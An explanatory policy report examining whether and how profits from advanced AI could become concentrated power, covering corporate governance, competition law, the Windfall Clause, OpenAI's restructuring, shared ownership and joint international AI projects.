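A company or government that made a fortune from AI would still have to turn the money into power over other companies and people. Laws on ownership and competition make that slower and sometimes impossible. Several proposals go further and call for agreements, made before anyone has earned extreme profits, to share those profits or ownership of the AI itself.

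### Why wealth does not buy control automatically

A buyer usually needs more than half of a company's votes to control it, and at some companies those votes are not for sale. Someone who bought every Anthropic share on the stock exchange still could not choose its board. The founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, shareholders elect three of the seven directors and an independent trust elects another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control has to agree.

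Directors of an ordinary company find it harder to refuse a rich buyer than directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, who can weigh considerations other than the price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He says its directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept Elon Musk's offer, which was far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought him unfit to own the company.

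Governments add their own rules:

| Rule | What it does | When it takes effect | How a buyer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of large shareholdings | Warns the company and other investors | In the US, within five business days of passing 5 percent | Hide shares behind other owners |
| Mandatory offers | Make a large shareholder offer to buy out everyone else | In the UK, at 30 percent of the votes | Pay the price, or stay below 30 percent |
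| Screening of foreign investment | Lets a government block a purchase or set conditions | Usually before the sale; a US review can take 105 days | Buy only at home |
| Seizure | Gives a government control of a company or its assets | Within days, if a law allows it | Move the assets abroad first |

Disclosure rules work badly against a buyer who does not fear a fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk in January 2025, alleging that in 2022 he had disclosed his Twitter stake 11 days late and saved at least $150 million by buying shares before the price rose. By then, he had owned the whole company for more than two years.

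Takeover defenses are stronger. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has an agreement that lets a foundation acquire enough special shares to resist a hostile buyer. The Dutch government can also block purchases of companies with sensitive technology. A leading AI company that tried to buy ASML, as Kokotajlo suggested it might, would probably need the government's consent.

But these rules apply to purchases. Tegmark's Omegas mostly start their own companies, and Davidson's leading company builds its own factories. Neither would have to make a takeover offer, and foreign investment rules would affect them only abroad.

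Seizure can stop a company that grows by building, and governments can act quickly. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory in response, and carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks. A government that acted against a leading AI company could face similar pressure if the country's hospitals and banks relied on the company's system.

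Courts can also reverse a seizure. President Truman took over most of the US steel industry in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. Congress could give a president that authority, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. None of this would restrain a government that used AI to dominate other countries, since it could change its own laws.

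### What competition law can reach

In the United States, a company does not break competition law just by being large or charging high prices. The government has to show that the company has monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept that power by excluding competitors, not merely by having a better product.

A company could therefore become enormous without being a monopolist. If it made a tenth of the sales in every industry, it would account for a tenth of the world economy but might not dominate any one market.

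Regulators can act earlier when companies merge. A merger of two companies with market shares of a and b percent raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by 2ab. Akimitsu put the index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150. If two developers with 20 percent each merged, it would rise by 800, to 1,950. US agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800, so they could challenge this merger before it happened. A developer could also reach 40 percent by winning customers, without any such review.

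The most concentrated parts of the AI industry are the hardest for US competition authorities to reach. As Akimitsu notes, the leading suppliers of chipmaking equipment and refined minerals are mostly foreign companies or controlled by foreign governments. The US government can negotiate or subsidize competitors, but it cannot easily break these suppliers up.

### How long the cases take

The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. In August 2024, a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because ChatGPT and similar products had become serious competitors by then. Both sides appealed.

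That took almost five years, not counting appeals. If AI software kept improving so that every six months a developer could do twice as much with the same computing power, the developer could do more than 800 times as much by the end of such a case.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, also from 2020, sought to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It failed partly because the market had changed. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the commission had not shown that Meta was still a monopolist, since people now spent much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. An AI company could make a similar argument whenever a new competitor appeared.

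Temporary orders are much faster than full investigations. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which would have left its own assistant there without rivals such as ChatGPT. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, before finishing its investigation. An order like this could preserve competitors' access during a long case, but only if a regulator noticed the problem in time.

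### Refusals to sell and cloud partnerships

Competition law only occasionally requires a company to sell to its rivals. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a ski company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor, apparently to harm that competitor's business.

OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor resembled that case, because it would have ended an existing business relationship. But Cursor could still have used other developers' models, so it would have been hard to show that OpenAI had a monopoly.

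In Europe, a company that refuses to share its property usually breaks the law only if it is dominant and rivals cannot do without that property. The EU's highest court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto. It ruled that a dominant company may have to give rivals access to a platform it built for others to use, even if they could survive without it.

These rules are stricter on a developer that sells its model and later withdraws it than on one that never sells it. They could therefore give a developer with a long lead another reason to keep its AI for internal use from the start.

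Cloud companies can gain influence over AI developers without buying them. In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights such as a share of revenue, a say in some decisions and access to the developers' technology, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch partners and for others to obtain computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

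Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. That October, Microsoft received a 27 percent stake and kept its access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Microsoft could therefore benefit from a breakthrough at OpenAI without being able to run the company.

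### The Windfall Clause

Competition law does not limit how much a company may earn. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would sign a contract now to give away part of any extremely large future profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) sketched a payment scale that works like income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

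The table applies this scale to a company whose annual profit equals 2 percent of the world output projected for 2026.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% of world output | $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next 0.9% | $1,137 billion | 1% | $11 billion |
| Next 1% | $1,263 billion | 20% | $253 billion |
| Total | $2,526 billion | 10.4% on average | $264 billion |

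For comparison, rich governments gave about $212 billion in foreign aid in 2024. The company would keep almost $2.3 trillion before tax. At 10 percent of world output, it would pay 18 percent of its profit and keep more than $10 trillion, so the Clause would not end its dominance.

A windfall clause could also make a race to build advanced AI a little safer, since a loser would have less reason to fear a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this with a model of competing developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with five teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If the winner donates 18 percent of the prize and every team values this money as much as its own, enmity (how much teams mind a rival winning) falls from 1 to 0.82 and the chance of disaster falls to 51 percent. Real companies would probably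 value the donations less, so the benefit would be smaller.

Someone would also have to decide who received the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest safeguards such as elected decision-makers and outside audits, but also propose giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. If a company could direct $264 billion a year to causes that helped it politically, the Clause would add to its power.

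### Why a company might sign

Signing the Clause costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million, although their stated assumptions give roughly $1 billion.

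Signing becomes expensive as the windfall gets closer. For a company with a 10 percent chance of owing $264 billion a year, starting in ten years, the same method gives a cost of about $112 billion. The companies most likely to owe money therefore have the strongest reason not to sign.

The low initial cost also matters legally, because US directors must act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though they would have seemed excessive in hindsight. A company that made the promise only once it expected a windfall would have more trouble defending it to shareholders.

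Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed the Clause. The 2020 report suggests letting a signatory sell new shares whose owners would be paid before the Clause's beneficiaries. This would help the company raise money but could leave less for everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues were themselves not very confident that companies should adopt the Clause.

A tax would not need companies' agreement. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a $2.5 trillion profit would produce $530 billion in tax, twice as much as the Clause would raise. But a government would probably spend most of the money at home, and the company might move some of its profits abroad. The Clause could send money to people in any country, and one company could adopt it without waiting for Congress.

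### Whether anyone could enforce it

A company facing a bill for hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong reason to avoid paying, and the 2020 report addresses some obvious ways it might try. The contract could count the profits of subsidiaries, so that moving money between them would not reduce the bill. Selling the AI to another company would not reduce it either if the price reflected the AI's full value, because the proceeds would count as profit.

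A developer could avoid the Clause more effectively by selling its technology early. If it sold for $100 billion before the technology was profitable, it would stay below the first threshold and owe nothing. The buyer, who had not signed the Clause, could keep the windfall.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, argues that English courts might do little about such a breach. Damages cover only losses that both sides could have expected when they signed the contract, and a judge might dismiss a future share of world output as "remote speculation." A court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but not if this would force the developer to break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith, or if the Clause were a promise of a gift, with nothing given in return.

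Breaking the contract could therefore be cheaper than honoring it. If a company owed $264 billion, expected a 60 percent chance of having to pay and would spend $1 billion on lawyers, refusing would cost it about $159 billion on average. The beneficiaries would have a better case once the company had reported its profits, because they could then sue for a definite debt instead of trying to prove the value of an unfinished technology.

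The essay suggests letting a panel of AI experts decide how much a broken promise was worth, though developers would try to appoint skeptics. It also recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that can't be bought elsewhere.

Even a perfect contract needs a government willing and able to enforce it. A court can order banks to freeze a company's accounts, but it would struggle to enforce its orders against a company that the government depended on or that controlled enough factories and weapons to resist. The 2019 paper concedes that the Clause probably cannot stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise. The Clause would work best for a company that was extremely profitable but still obeyed the law.

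### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019. Its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, long before its profits were large enough to reach it.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that its cap on investors' profits made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many good ones, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025). If profits were going to be modest, the cap would have cost investors little, yet some evidently wanted it gone. SoftBank could have reduced its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

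In place of the cap, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

The table's simplified comparison assumes that investors put in $10 billion, that every investor's return was capped at 100 times the amount invested, and that the company issued no more shares.

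| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful and much less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. The Foundation can also receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company says the number of shares could be significant but gives no formula there.

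The Foundation still appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. At the time of the restructuring, however, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also due to sit on the company's board, and one of those was to leave it within a year. Directors on both boards might be reluctant to overrule their own decisions.

*The OpenAI governance transition* reports that two state attorneys general had to approve the change and insisted that a nonprofit remain in charge. Musk, an early donor, sued to undo the change, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The attorneys general could bargain because the law gave them authority over charities. Without such oversight, a company that signed a Windfall Clause might find it easier to change the terms.

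Anthropic voluntarily pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund in its November 2026 prospectus. Its founders also promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's value on its first day of trading, 5 percent would be worth about $88 billion. The fund would gain as Anthropic grew, but other shareholders would still own up to 95 percent of the company.

### Open Global Investment

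Another way to share the profits is to let people worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes this together with stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation, and government rules for responsible development. Countries could add international agreements where they wanted them. The model could work with one company or several, most likely in the United States.

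The proposal is close to how companies already work. Bostrom calls the existing system an "imperfect and partial approximation" of it and says he is not highly confident in the idea. Anthropic moved somewhat closer to this model when it listed on the stock market in November, because ordinary investors could then buy its shares.

Wide ownership could weaken the motive to seize an AI company or race against it. If a foreign government's pension fund owned 5 percent of the leading developer, that country's citizens would gain from the developer's success and lose from an attack on it. Investors also understand shares, and courts have long experience of protecting them. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom considers this familiarity an advantage over untested institutions.

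But a foreign investor's shares are safe only while the host government protects them. The United States could freeze a Chinese fund's stake during a crisis, which is when China would most need reassurance. It also screens foreign investments that bring a board seat or access to sensitive technology. A foreign government might therefore receive dividends but have no influence over how the company used its AI, and dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared military defeat.

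Even widespread ownership would be unequal. The richest tenth of the world's adults own about three-quarters of its wealth, while the poorest half own about 2 percent. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, someone with no savings would get none of the windfall. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but poor countries could afford fewer.

### Public stakes

A government can also own part of a developer. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already promised the company. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

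A 10 percent share of the $2.5 trillion profit in the earlier example would be worth about $253 billion a year, almost as much as the Windfall Clause payment. The government would already own the shares, so it would not have to enforce a promise later. The public would then have less reason to demand that the government seize the company. The directors could still keep the profits in the business instead of paying dividends, though the government could sell some of its shares if it needed cash.

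A government that owned part of a developer would profit from the developer's market power, so it might become less willing to enforce competition law, restrict a dangerous model or help a competitor. Citizens of other countries would receive nothing unless their own governments owned shares too.

Governments can gain control of a company without owning much of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government stop the developer from abusing its power. It could also let a president direct the developer's AI toward his own political ends, so it matters who can overrule the veto.

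### A joint project among allies

Governments could instead pool their resources and develop frontier AI together with companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private project led by the United States and its allies. It would start with a small pilot, grow if that succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

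Access to chips would give companies and countries a reason to join. Only countries with approved safety rules could import the most advanced chips, and an international agency would check compliance. Belfield argues that these import limits could be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment, because many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each nuclear item that governments control has between 6 and 59.

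A joint project would give its members less reason to race, since none would have to fear that another would win alone. Their governments could also prevent one company from keeping all the profits. But Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. They would be much less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or with computers spread over many sites.

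The same project would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first organization to build AI far beyond human ability might quickly automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever controlled the project could then decide what happened to everyone else. This speculative scenario applies to a government project as much as to a company's.

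Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accepts the monopoly but proposes ways to stop the leading country from turning it into a dictatorship. Its main model is Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States at first provided most of the money and had most of the votes, but a later agreement limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. In an AI project, such a limit would help only if the other members could stop the country that hosted the computers from taking them over.

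Countries outside the project would have the most to fear. Davidson thinks the United States and its main allies are already large enough, taken together, to outgrow the rest of the world. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's final phase, after the allies have combined their efforts. China would have little reason to wait that long before building a competing project or trying to disrupt the allies' project.
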